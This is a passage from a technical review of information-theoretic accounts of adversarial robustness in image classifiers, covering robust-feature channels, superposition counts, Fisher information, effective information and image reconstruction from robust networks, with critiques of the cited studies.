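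$$L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k\left[\frac{s_k^2}{\sigma_k^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma_k^2}{s_k^2} - 1\right]$$

The first term is the classification loss with the noise present, and sₖ² is the channel's natural variance. The sum is a proxy for input information in the bottleneck objective, because it penalises noise too weak to hide any of a channel's detail. A channel counts as robust for that image if its noise variance ends up larger than the largest natural variance of any channel, on the reasoning that the prediction can survive heavy noise there. All other channels count as non-robust.

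Kim and colleagues then passed only one group of channels at a time to the rest of the network. They used the grouping found on the clean image for the attacked version too. These are their accuracies for VGG-16, a standard convolutional network:

| Data set and images | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 79.7% | 99.9% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, under PGD | 44.7% | 99.4% | 20.6% |
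| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 34.0% | 83.1% | 7.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, under PGD | 16.1% | 77.6% | 4.7% |

Kim and colleagues also sorted the channels using the attacked images. When a PGD attack fooled the CIFAR-10 network, the non-robust channels alone gave the same wrong answer as the whole network 93.4% of the time. They concluded that easily manipulated non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples.

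However, the robust channels' accuracy is suspiciously high. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they are more than twice as accurate as the whole layer. This is probably because the sorting uses the true label, through the classification loss, so it can keep the channels that favour the right answer for a given image and drop those that oppose it. The choice of channels can itself reveal the answer, since including or excluding just four channels gives 16 combinations, enough to encode one of ten classes. The 93.4% figure has a similar weakness, because removing the channels that support the true label leaves those that support the mistaken one.

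Repeating the sorting with a deliberately wrong label would be a useful control. If the "robust" channels then predicted that label with high accuracy, the result would come from how the channels were selected.

An attack experiment by Kim and colleagues also suggests that the two groups differ less than the table implies. Amplifying the gradients of the non-robust channels in the attack lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 79.7% to 27.4%. Amplifying those of the robust channels instead lowered it to 35.9%.

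The number of robust channels also depends on β. The penalty is smallest when a channel's noise equals its natural variance, which can't exceed the threshold, so a stronger penalty moves channels out of the robust group. Kim and colleagues found fewer robust channels as β rose, and above β = 5 the non-robust group became the more accurate one in some networks.

The method classified few channels as robust in normally trained networks, and the non-robust group was more accurate. This agrees with the idea that normal training relies heavily on non-robust features, but the method again used the true labels to sort the channels.

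### Counting features by entropy

Another way to describe a representation is to count its features without deciding which are robust. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features share units, so counting units isn't enough. This sharing is called superposition, and it makes features interfere with one another. An attacker might exploit the interference by slightly changing many features that all affect the same target.

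Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's outputs x as a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and to rebuild the outputs from that list. Its training minimises

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where x′ is the rebuilt output and the second term penalises the total activity in the list. Each entry in the list counts as a feature. Its share pᵢ is its activity summed over many images, divided by the summed activity of all the features. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

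$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If four features are equally active, each has a share of 0.25 and F is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker features count for less. F divided by the number of units measures superposition, so an F of 2.6 in a two-unit layer means 1.3 effective features per unit.

The entropy in F describes how activity is spread over features. It doesn't measure information about the input, which depends on how the representation varies between images. Four equally active features whose strengths are the same for every image give F = 4 but carry no information about the image. A single feature with 1,024 equally likely strengths gives F = 1 but can carry 10 bits.

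Bereska and colleagues tested the method on toy networks with known features, where the autoencoder's measure of superposition had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference value. But the feature count, F, depends on the autoencoder's settings. With a weak activity penalty, F kept growing as they allowed longer lists of features, because the autoencoder split single features into several. They recommend comparing networks only under identical settings and not treating F as a literal number of features.

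### When adversarial training adds features

Researchers studying toy models had predicted that adversarial training would always reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this by training networks against PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes and network size, and measured F on both clean and attacked images.

| Task or network | Effect of adversarial training on the feature count |
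|---|---|
| Two classes | Rises, up to double |
| Three classes | Rises under weak attacks, falls under stronger ones |
| Ten classes | Falls by up to 60%, mainly in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 units | Falls, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | Rises, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Falls by up to half |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Rises up to fourfold |

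Relative to normal training, adversarial training produced fewer features on harder tasks than on easier ones, and more in larger networks than in smaller ones. For example, the relative count was lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST with the same numbers of classes. When Bereska and colleagues narrowed ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, adversarial training no longer increased the number of features in its late layers. They suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one already short of capacity has to drop some.

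If that is right, robustness doesn't require a network to represent fewer things. But the pattern has exceptions, including two-class networks with lower counts than three-class ones. The trend with ResNet-18's width is based on only four widths, and the experiments don't show whether the change in the count causes robustness or just accompanies it.

The size of a layer's activations could also affect the feature count. Multiplying every feature's activity by the same number leaves F unchanged, but the features the autoencoder learns depend on the scale of the layer's outputs. Halving those outputs cuts the squared rebuilding error to a quarter but the activity penalty only to half, which is equivalent to doubling the penalty λ. Bereska and colleagues used the same penalty for every network and don't mention rescaling the outputs. If adversarial training shrinks a layer's activations, the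 autoencoder may find fewer features there for that reason alone.

### Easier reconstruction in robust networks

The results in Gorton and Lewis (2025), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, were closer to the original prediction. Adversarial training reduced superposition in toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, the normally trained one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

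Gorton and Lewis also trained sparse autoencoders on published ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet with different levels of adversarial training. They standardised each network's activations first, so differences in overall scale shouldn't matter. When the autoencoders could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time, they rebuilt the outputs of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this result as a sign of less superposition and said they had no other hypothesis to explain it.

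Alternatively, a robust network's outputs may vary in fewer independent directions. If nearly all the variation lay along eight directions, eight active features could rebuild the outputs well, with or without superposition. Effective rank would help to test this. The eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance matrix give the variance along each independent direction. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of their shares of the total, as for F. Effective rank can't exceed the number of units, so it can't detect superposition, but it would show whether the variation had become concentrated.

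Another check would be to measure intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the possibly curved surface on which the outputs lie. Few studies seem to compare either quantity directly between normally and adversarially trained image classifiers, so this alternative remains open.

The two studies may not conflict. ImageNet is a much harder task for a ResNet-18 than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues' pattern predicts a reduction when a task strains a network's capacity. The studies also use different measures. One describes how evenly activity is spread over features, and the other describes how well a few features can rebuild the outputs. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or the measures.

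Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features in attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet-18, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that a strong attack works by changing many interfering features at once. But an autoencoder may also need more features to describe outputs unlike those it was trained on. Counting the active features in images with random noise of equal size would help test this.

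## Fisher information and the sensitivity of representations to small input changes

Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of a representation responds to a small change in the image. Unlike a count of bits or features, it depends on how far apart images are. Stretching every image tenfold along one direction and adjusting the network to match would leave mutual information unchanged, but it would make that direction ten times harder to attack, because an attacker's limit applies to pixel values.

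Terzi and colleagues used Fisher information to argue that adversarial training makes representations less sensitive to small changes in the image, and that a less sensitive representation holds less information about the image. There is good evidence that sensitivity falls, but concluding from this that the representation holds less information requires a further assumption.

### The Fisher information matrix

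The definition needs a representation with some randomness, so that each image x gives a distribution p(t|x) over possible values t. A classifier's probabilities for the labels are one such distribution, and a layer with added noise gives another. The gradient of log p(t|x) with respect to x shows how the log-probability of t changes as each pixel value rises. The Fisher information at x is the average of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose:

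$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim p(t\mid x)}\left[\nabla_x \log p(t\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(t\mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

The matrix has one row and one column for each pixel value, so it is 3,072 by 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Averaging S(x) over the images gives the Fisher information of the representation.

If a layer computes f(x) and then adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every unit, the Fisher information S(x) is JᵀJ/σ², where J is the input Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every pixel value. It therefore depends on the size of the response relative to the noise. For example, a single unit with slope 3 has a Fisher information of 9 when σ is 1, and of 1 when σ is 3.

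Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) proved in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* that a smooth, reversible transformation of the representation leaves the sum of the Fisher information matrix's eigenvalues unchanged. For example, halving every activation also halves the noise, so Fisher information avoids the scale problem of binning and kernel estimates. It does depend on scale if the researcher adds noise of a fixed size after the transformation.

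### The worst small change and the average one

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a perturbation δ shifts the distribution. It is the average drop in the log-probability of t when x becomes x + δ:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim p(t\mid x)}\left[\ln p(t\mid x) - \ln p(t\mid x+\delta)\right]$$

For a small δ, one can replace the last term with its second-order expansion, where g is the gradient of the log-probability and H its matrix of second derivatives:

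$$\ln p(t\mid x+\delta) \approx \ln p(t\mid x) + \delta^{\top} g + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Probabilities add up to 1 for every image, so their total has no slope and the average of g is zero. Differentiating once more shows that the average of H is −S(x). Two terms drop out, which leaves

$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} S(x)\,\delta$$

Now split δ, which has length ε, along the eigenvectors of S(x). If a share aᵢ² of its squared length lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, then

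$$D \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\sum_i a_i^2\lambda_i$$

The shares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when the whole perturbation lies along the top eigenvector, where it equals λ₁. Random noise over n pixel values has an average share of 1/n in each direction, so it gives the plain average:

$$D_{\text{worst}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\lambda_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lambda_i$$

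(Pensia and colleagues state that the shift is ε²/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues in every direction. That sum is an upper limit, which a perturbation reaches only if there is a single nonzero eigenvalue and it points that way.)

Image classifiers are far more sensitive to the worst small perturbation than to random noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* that the Fisher matrix of the label probabilities has no more nonzero eigenvalues than there are classes. The maximum is actually one fewer, because the gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, sum to zero. A ten-class network on CIFAR-10 therefore has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues out of 3,072, and the worst small perturbation shifts its output at least 341 times as far as random noise of the same length. This helps explain why Goodfellow and colleagues gained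 so little by training on random noise.

Terzi and colleagues connect this to adversarial training by writing the training objective as the loss on clean images plus a penalty on the largest KL divergence within the limit ε, the form TRADES uses. For small ε, the penalty is proportional to λ₁. Standard adversarial training does not have exactly this form, but it also discourages large shifts near each image.

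Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) give a more exact result in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. They consider an attack that pushes the network's raw outputs as far as possible from their clean values. If the perturbation limit is small enough that the network is linear within it, and the attack takes very large steps before projecting back to within the limit, training against this attack is equivalent to penalising a norm of the input Jacobian. For ℓ2 distances, this norm is the Jacobian's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input vector.

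Each attack step sends the perturbation forward through the Jacobian J and back through its transpose, which multiplies the perturbation's component along each eigenvector of JᵀJ by the corresponding eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, a perturbation with components (1, 1) becomes (100, 1) after one pass and (10,000, 1) after two, which points almost exactly in the worst direction.

Penalising the Jacobian all the way towards zero harms performance, however, as *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) reports.

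### A logistic classifier

Terzi and colleagues illustrate the matrix with a classifier that has two labels, 1 and −1, and gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wᵀx)), where w is its vector of weights. The gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)w for label 1 and −pw for label −1. Weighting each case by its probability gives

$$S(x) = p(1-p)^2\,ww^{\top} + (1-p)p^2\,ww^{\top} = p(1-p)\,ww^{\top}$$

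For a binary logistic classifier with weights w and predicted class probability p, the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input, averaged over images, is cwwᵀ, where c is the mean of p(1 − p). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is c‖w‖², and small input changes of a given size affect the predicted distribution most when they are along w.

If w = (3, 4), then ‖w‖² = 25, and for an image with p = 0.9 the eigenvalue is 0.09 × 25 = 2.25. For a perturbation of length 0.1, the approximation gives an output shift of 0.0113 nats, and the exact shift towards the other label is 0.0129 nats. At length 1, the approximation is no longer reliable, giving 1.13 nats when the exact value is 2.26.

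A classifier can lower c‖w‖² by shrinking its weights or by becoming more confident, and the second option may not make it any safer:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of w | 10 | 1 |
| Probability of the right label | 99.9% | 80% |
| Largest Fisher eigenvalue | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Smallest perturbation that changes the label | 0.69 | 1.39 |

Classifier A has lower Fisher information than the other classifier, but a perturbation half as large fools it. Its probability curve is nearly flat at the image and very steep a little further away. Zhang, Li and colleagues interpret a low eigenvalue caused by high confidence as a sign of a stable region, which this example contradicts.

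Zhang, Li and colleagues' own measurements include a similar mismatch. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer had a lower average top eigenvalue than a ResNet-18 (0.61 vs. 0.77), yet PGD succeeded more often against the transformer (97% vs. 89%). So did the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label (39% vs. 23%). Differences in confidence could be the cause, but the researchers didn't test this.

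The Fisher matrix also does not depend on which label is correct. In the logistic example, moving the input along +w makes label 1 more likely and moving it along −w makes label 1 less likely, but the Fisher approximation gives both changes the same size. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train networks on images moved along the top eigenvector, which they can find from a ten-by-ten matrix when there are ten classes. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and their published algorithm does not check which sign raises the loss.

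### Weight noise and effective information

Adversarial training acts on a network's output, but Terzi and colleagues make a claim about the representation before the last layer. Low sensitivity in the output does not guarantee low sensitivity in that representation. Pensia and colleagues proved that the total Fisher information of a prediction can't exceed that of the representation it comes from, and Terzi and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear last layer. Neither result holds in reverse. If a representation has two units and the last layer uses only one, the other can change greatly in response to tiny input changes without affecting any prediction.

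Effective information deals with this problem by counting only what the network uses. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, introduced it partly because the ordinary mutual information of a deterministic network is degenerate. They add imaginary Gaussian noise to the trained weights θ and ask how much information about the image survives in the representation:

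$$I_{\text{eff}}(X;T) = I(X;T_\xi), \qquad T_\xi = f_{\theta+\xi}(X), \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}\left(0,\,\beta F_\theta^{-1}\right)$$

F_θ is the Fisher information of the weights, defined as before, except that the gradient is with respect to the weights and the distribution is over labels. The number β sets the overall noise level. The less a weight affects the predictions, the more noise it gets. In the two-unit example, the weights used only by the unread unit get unlimited noise, so the information in that unit is no longer counted.

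Terzi and colleagues motivate the noise by the randomness of training on small batches of images. Achille and colleagues say that the Gaussian noise is only a tool for measurement and is never applied to the network. Effective information therefore depends on the chosen noise model as well as the network.

For small noise, the representation is approximately Gaussian around its usual value. If Jₓ holds its slopes with respect to the image and J_θ its slopes with respect to the weights, its Fisher information is

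$$F_{T\mid x} \approx J_x^{\top}\left(\beta\,J_\theta F_\theta^{-1}J_\theta^{\top}\right)^{-1}J_x$$

(Both papers print J_θF_θJ_θᵀ/β in the middle, but the inverse is what follows from the noise in their own proof. In either version, the result falls if F_θ falls and the slopes stay the same.)

To get from here to bits, Achille and colleagues use an approximation that Brunel and Nadal published in 1998. Suppose that, once the representation is known, the images that could have produced it form a narrow Gaussian cloud. Its covariance is roughly the inverse of the Fisher matrix, since the representation pins down an image most precisely in the directions to which it responds most. Subtracting the entropy of that cloud from the entropy of the images gives

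$$I_{\text{eff}}(X;T) \approx H(X) - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac12\log\frac{(2\pi e)^n}{|F_{T\mid x}|}\right]$$

where |F| is the determinant, the product of all n eigenvalues. Terzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training lowers this determinant and so compresses the data much as the information bottleneck does.

### Same determinant, different worst case

Adversarial training penalises the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, but the formula for information depends on the product of all the eigenvalues. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 100 and 1 has the same determinant as one with eigenvalues 10 and 10, so the formula gives both representations the same information. However, the worst perturbation of a given size shifts the second representation only a tenth as far in KL divergence.

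The formula can be checked on an example with an exact answer, in which the image consists of two independent Gaussian values with variance 1 and the representation is a linear function of them plus Gaussian noise. The exact information is half the sum of log₂(1 + λᵢ), while the determinant formula gives half the sum of log₂λᵢ. The last column of the table is an upper bound that Pensia and colleagues derived from the sum of the eigenvalues, which in this example is log₂(1 + (λ₁ + λ₂)/2).

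| Eigenvalues | Determinant formula | Exact information | Ceiling from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 3.32 bits | 3.83 bits | 5.69 bits |
| 10 and 10 | 3.32 bits | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 20 and 20 | 4.32 bits | 4.39 bits | 4.39 bits |
| 10 and 0.1 | 0 bits | 1.80 bits | 2.60 bits |

Changing the eigenvalues from (100, 1) to (20, 20) makes the representation five times less sensitive in its worst direction, but raises its information from 3.83 to 4.39 bits, even as the ceiling falls from 5.69 to 4.39 bits. A limit on the eigenvalues also limits the information, so in one sense robustness does imply compression, as Pensia and colleagues describe their result. But a normally trained network may hold far less information than its ceiling allows, so lowering the ceiling need not remove any.

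Terzi and colleagues' conclusion therefore assumes that the smaller eigenvalues don't grow enough to offset the fall in the largest. This assumption would hold if adversarial training shrank the whole spectrum, as in the step from (100, 1) to (10, 0.1), but the training objective doesn't guarantee that. When the largest eigenvalue is 10, raising another from 1 to 10 doesn't change the worst-case penalty, so training can favour the increase if the network needs the extra detail to recognise its classes.

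One defence aims for a more even spectrum. In *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*, Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024) constrain a network to be partially isometric around its training images, which in general means that it preserves lengths in some directions and maps the rest to zero. They report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 this made networks substantially more robust to medium-sized perturbations than a plain Jacobian penalty did.

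The determinant formula also gives minus infinity bits for a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network's last hidden layer has 512 units, so the Fisher matrix above has at most 512 nonzero eigenvalues. At least 2,560 of its 3,072 eigenvalues are therefore zero, which makes the determinant zero. The assumption of a narrow cloud fails because the representation doesn't constrain the image at all in the directions with zero eigenvalues. One could restrict the calculation to the directions in which natural images vary, or use a formula like the exact one above, where a zero eigenvalue adds zero bits, but Terzi and colleagues do neither.

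### What measured Jacobians show

Researchers can measure whether the whole spectrum shrinks. Roth and colleagues calculated all the singular values of the Jacobian for the second-to-last layer of a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, using 200 test images and their attacked versions. Adversarial training made these values much smaller. If the noise in the representation is fixed, the Fisher eigenvalues equal the squared singular values divided by the noise variance. This result is therefore the closest direct evidence for the missing assumption.

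However, smaller activations alone would also lower the singular values, and Roth and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. Dividing each network's singular values by their average would show whether adversarial training changes the shape of the spectrum or only its scale. The small singular values affect the determinant as much as the large ones do, but *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that most robustness research has focused on constraining the large ones.

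The evidence for lower sensitivity in the worst direction is stronger. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations line up closely with the top singular vectors. They also trained networks with a penalty on the largest singular value at each training image, choosing the penalty's strength so that accuracy on clean images matched that of the adversarially trained network. These networks were as robust as the adversarially trained one. Penalizing only the weight matrices, without regard to the data, gave little robustness.

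A smaller eigenvalue does not guarantee robustness. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared a normally trained ResNet-18 with one trained against the Carlini–Wagner attack, using 500 images. The average top eigenvalue of the output's Fisher matrix fell from 2.38 to 0.82, and the attack's success rate fell from 93.6% to 29.6%. PGD still succeeded on 86.7% of images against the adversarially trained network. They attribute this to training on one attack and testing with another, but if the eigenvalue measured vulnerability to attacks in general, a drop of two thirds should have helped more against PGD.

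*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements, from ResNet-50 networks trained adversarially on ImageNet with ℓ2 perturbation limits from 0.03 to 5. As the limit grew, the average eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which is the average squared response that the Jacobian J predicts for a random perturbation, fell about 1,700-fold. This fits the account of Terzi and colleagues, although the measurement is again not corrected for activation size.

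Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured how far from an image the Jacobian's prediction stays accurate to within 10%. They express distance in grey levels, where one level is a typical change of 1 per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale. The prediction stayed accurate up to a distance of 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels in every adversarially trained network, about the same as with normal training. The ℓ2 limit of 3 that Terzi and colleagues used for their ImageNet networks is about 2 grey levels, or nine times that distance. The derivation with ε²/2 assumes perturbations small enough for the local slopes to hold, but these networks train on larger ones.

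Outside the accurate range, the robust networks respond much more than their slopes predict. In the network with the largest limit, the squared response peaked at 658 times the prediction, compared with 2.6 times after normal training. But its prediction was 1,700 times smaller than the normal network's, so its peak response per unit of squared perturbation was only about seven times lower. The sevenfold figure is rough because it multiplies medians and the peaks occur at different distances, 37 and 3.7 grey levels. The Fisher matrix at the image may therefore exaggerate how much adversarial training changes a network's response to larger perturbations.

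Roth and colleagues had reported that adversarially trained networks are much more linear around their data, and that the Jacobian describes them well up to the training limit. Both findings can be right. Roth and colleagues measured the absolute gap between the actual and predicted outputs, and that gap shrinks if the network responds less to everything. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared the actual response with the size of the prediction. The studies also used different networks and data sets, so a direct test would apply both measures to the same networks.

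### Information in the weights

The same weight noise gives a measure of how much a network has stored about its training data. Achille and colleagues choose one distribution over the weights before seeing the data, P, and another afterwards, Q. They then look for the Q that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\left[L(\theta)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$$

where L is the training loss. The KL divergence between the best Q and P is the information in the weights at level β. A weight that can vary widely without raising the loss needs few bits, while one that must stay close to an exact value needs many.

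Suppose P is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and a trained weight has the value 1. Describing the weight takes 1.2 bits if it tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it tolerates only 0.01.

The total depends heavily on the choice of P and Q. In a toy problem with one parameter, Achille and colleagues got 4,000 to 5,000 nats with Gaussian distributions, and about 4 nats when P was the average outcome of training over many data sets. The totals are therefore useful only for comparing networks under the same choice of P and Q.

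Terzi and colleagues made such a comparison for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. As the ℓ2 limit used in training grew, the log-variance of the noise that the weights could tolerate rose, so the information in the weights fell. They plot this result but don't give figures in the text. If the noise on each weight is independent, the sum of the log-variances equals the negative log-determinant of F_θ plus a constant, which makes this result more relevant to the claim about information than a fall in the largest eigenvalue would be. A lower F_θ also lowers effective information, provided changes in the slopes J_θ and Jₓ don't offset this.

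The scale of the weights complicates the comparison. ResNets normalise the outputs of their convolutional layers, so doubling such a layer's weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged but lets the layer tolerate noise with four times the variance. Larger weights could therefore be mistaken for less information. Terzi and colleagues measured the overall size of the weights because the logistic example had suggested that adversarial training would shrink it. It fell only for limits above 1, and they suggest that there may be two regimes. Weight size could explain the greater tolerance to noise for limits below 1, but not easily for those above 1, where the smaller weights should tolerate less noise.

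A network that learns less about its task would also have less information in its weights. When Achille and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only some of the CIFAR-10 classes, the Fisher information of its weights was lower than with all ten. Adversarially trained networks usually fit their training labels less well, so their weights may contain less information about the task, including information unrelated to robustness. The Fisher information also fell when Achille and colleagues used smaller batches, so a fair comparison has to hold both accuracy and training settings fixed.

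Terzi and colleagues also infer that adversarial training lowers the mutual information between the weights and the training set. In their approximation, this depends on F_θ and on how far the final weights move when the training set changes slightly. They measured only F_θ. Adversarial training could lower F_θ and still increase the information the weights store about the training images if it made the final weights depend more heavily on each image.

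## Why images can be reconstructed from networks that are said to discard information

Terzi and colleagues concluded that adversarial training reduces the information a network keeps about an image, but Engstrom and colleagues found that it makes the image easier to reconstruct. Both results can be right, because a representation can contain a detail that one reconstruction method recovers and another misses.

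### Searching for a matching image

Engstrom and colleagues used the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 as the representation R. To reconstruct an image x, they searched for an image x̂ that minimises

$$\lVert R(\hat x) - R(x)\rVert_2$$

The search started from random noise or an unrelated photograph and took 10,000 gradient steps, with no extra term to favour natural-looking images. The networks sorted images into nine broad groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and insects. The adversarially trained network, which was trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3 on changes to each image, labelled 92.4% of unaltered images and 81.9% of attacked images correctly. The normally trained network labelled 98.0% of unaltered images and 4.7% of attacked images correctly.

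Even when the search started from noise, it produced recognisable versions of the targets with the robust network, including artificial patterns, but images that made no sense to a person with the normal network. Those images still matched the targets' representations. In the normal network, the search could get close to a target's representation even when Engstrom and colleagues limited how far it could move from a starting photograph, whereas in the robust network this took changes much larger than the limit used in training.

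A small example shows how this can happen without any difference in information. Suppose an image has two pixel values, a and b, and b is zero in every natural image. One network computes T = a + 10b and another computes T = a + 0.1b. On natural images both give T = a, so both keep everything about the image. Now let the target be (1, 0) and start the search at (0, 0). Gradient descent moves in the direction of the weights until T reaches 1:

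| Network | Image the search finds | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| T = a + 10b | (0.01, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| T = a + 0.1b | (0.99, 0.10) | 1.00 |

The first result is still almost the starting image, while the second is close to the target. The first network is also much easier to attack, since raising b by 0.1 changes T by 1.

A failed search therefore shows that some unnatural image has nearly the same representation as the target. Mutual information depends only on images that occur in the data, so these matches don't affect it. Someone who knew that b is always zero could reconstruct the target perfectly from either network.

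### Training a decoder instead

A decoder is a second network, trained on pairs of representations and images, that produces an image from a new representation in one pass. It can learn from its training what natural images look like. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained decoders of the same design for normally and adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They measured reconstruction quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the average squared pixel error falls.

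| Network and what the decoder learned to match | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pixels | 17.6 dB | 19.9 dB |
| AlexNet, pixels and representation | 14.5 dB | 17.2 dB |
| AlexNet, pixels, representation and realism | 15.1 dB | 17.2 dB |
| VGG-16, pixels and representation | 18.4 dB | 21.1 dB |

The first row is the cleanest test because, in the others, training the decoder sends gradients back through the classifier, so a classifier with smoother gradients could still have an advantage. A gain of 2.3 dB corresponds to roughly 42% less squared error. The robust networks also scored better on a measure of perceptual similarity in three of the four comparisons, but the normal network scored slightly better in the third row.

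Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, took on a harder task, reconstructing 64-by-64-pixel images from only the 1,000 class scores at the end of an ImageNet classifier. Without using the classifier's gradients, they trained a decoder to produce images that a third network couldn't distinguish from real images with the same scores. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images from a robust and a normal ResNet-152, and judged the robust network's version closer to the original 76.5% of the time. The perceptual distance between reconstruction and original was 0.314 for the robust network and 0.376 for the normal one.

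Teterwak and colleagues concluded that smoother gradients can't be the whole explanation and that robust networks capture more information. Their experiment establishes the first conclusion but not the second. Their reconstructions from the normal network also kept colours, textures and backgrounds, and they attributed the poorer results of earlier studies to weaker decoders. A still stronger decoder might recover more from the normal network and narrow the gap between the two kinds of network.

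### Usable information

Usable information makes the dependence on the decoder explicit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set 𝒱 of decoders that someone is able to use. Each decoder f takes a representation and gives a probability to every possible image. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the set can achieve:

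$$H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid T) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[T](X)\right]$$

Usable information is the amount by which the representation lowers this loss:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to X) = H_{\mathcal V}(X) - H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid T)$$

H𝒱(X) is the lowest loss that a decoder in 𝒱 can achieve without the representation. If 𝒱 contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. The same definition works for labels, with Y in place of X.

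Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could recover the text, so encryption removes no mutual information, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though processing can never increase mutual information.

Suppose a layer has two units, each equally likely to output 0 or 1, and the label is their XOR. The layer has 1 bit of label information, but a linear classifier can do no better than guess, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer adds a unit that multiplies the two outputs, a linear classifier can compute the label, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, a 2026 paper, describes how learned representations can also have high total information but low usable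 information when the encoding is highly nonlinear.

Reversible maps preserve mutual information, so if standard and robust networks both map natural images one-to-one, they keep the same number of bits about them. Reconstruction experiments then measure how much of that information a particular decoder can use. The decoders that Rojas-Gomez and colleagues and Teterwak and colleagues trained could use more of it from the robust networks.

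The robust VGG-16 probably had less usable label information than the normal one, since it labelled 48.7% of images correctly compared with 65.0%. On an information plane drawn with usable information, the robust network would therefore sit lower (less label information) and further to the right (more input information). Zhang and colleagues' binned and kernel estimates had put robust networks lower and further to the left. The studies used different networks and also measured different things. A fixed-scale estimate falls when activations shrink, whereas a decoder can learn to rescale them.

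### Effective images

Terzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle in a related way. They argue that a classifier can leave irrelevant detail in its representation as long as it doesn't use that detail. Their effective information counts only what survives noise in the weights. To show what survives, they define an effective image:

$$x_{\text{eff}} = \arg\min_{x'}\ \lVert f_{\theta+\xi}(x) - f_{\theta}(x')\rVert_2$$

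Here f is the part of the network that produces the representation, θ is its weights and ξ is the noise. One computes the image's representation with noisy weights, then searches for an image that gives the same representation with clean weights. The search cannot recover details that the noise destroys. Terzi and colleagues present the resulting images as pictures of what the classifier effectively uses. They also note that green is closely tied to the frog class in CIFAR-10, which they blame on the data set's lack of variety.

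An effective image is only an illustration, because it depends on one random draw of the noise and on a search that may fail. Losing information means that possible images become harder to tell apart, which a single reconstruction can't show.

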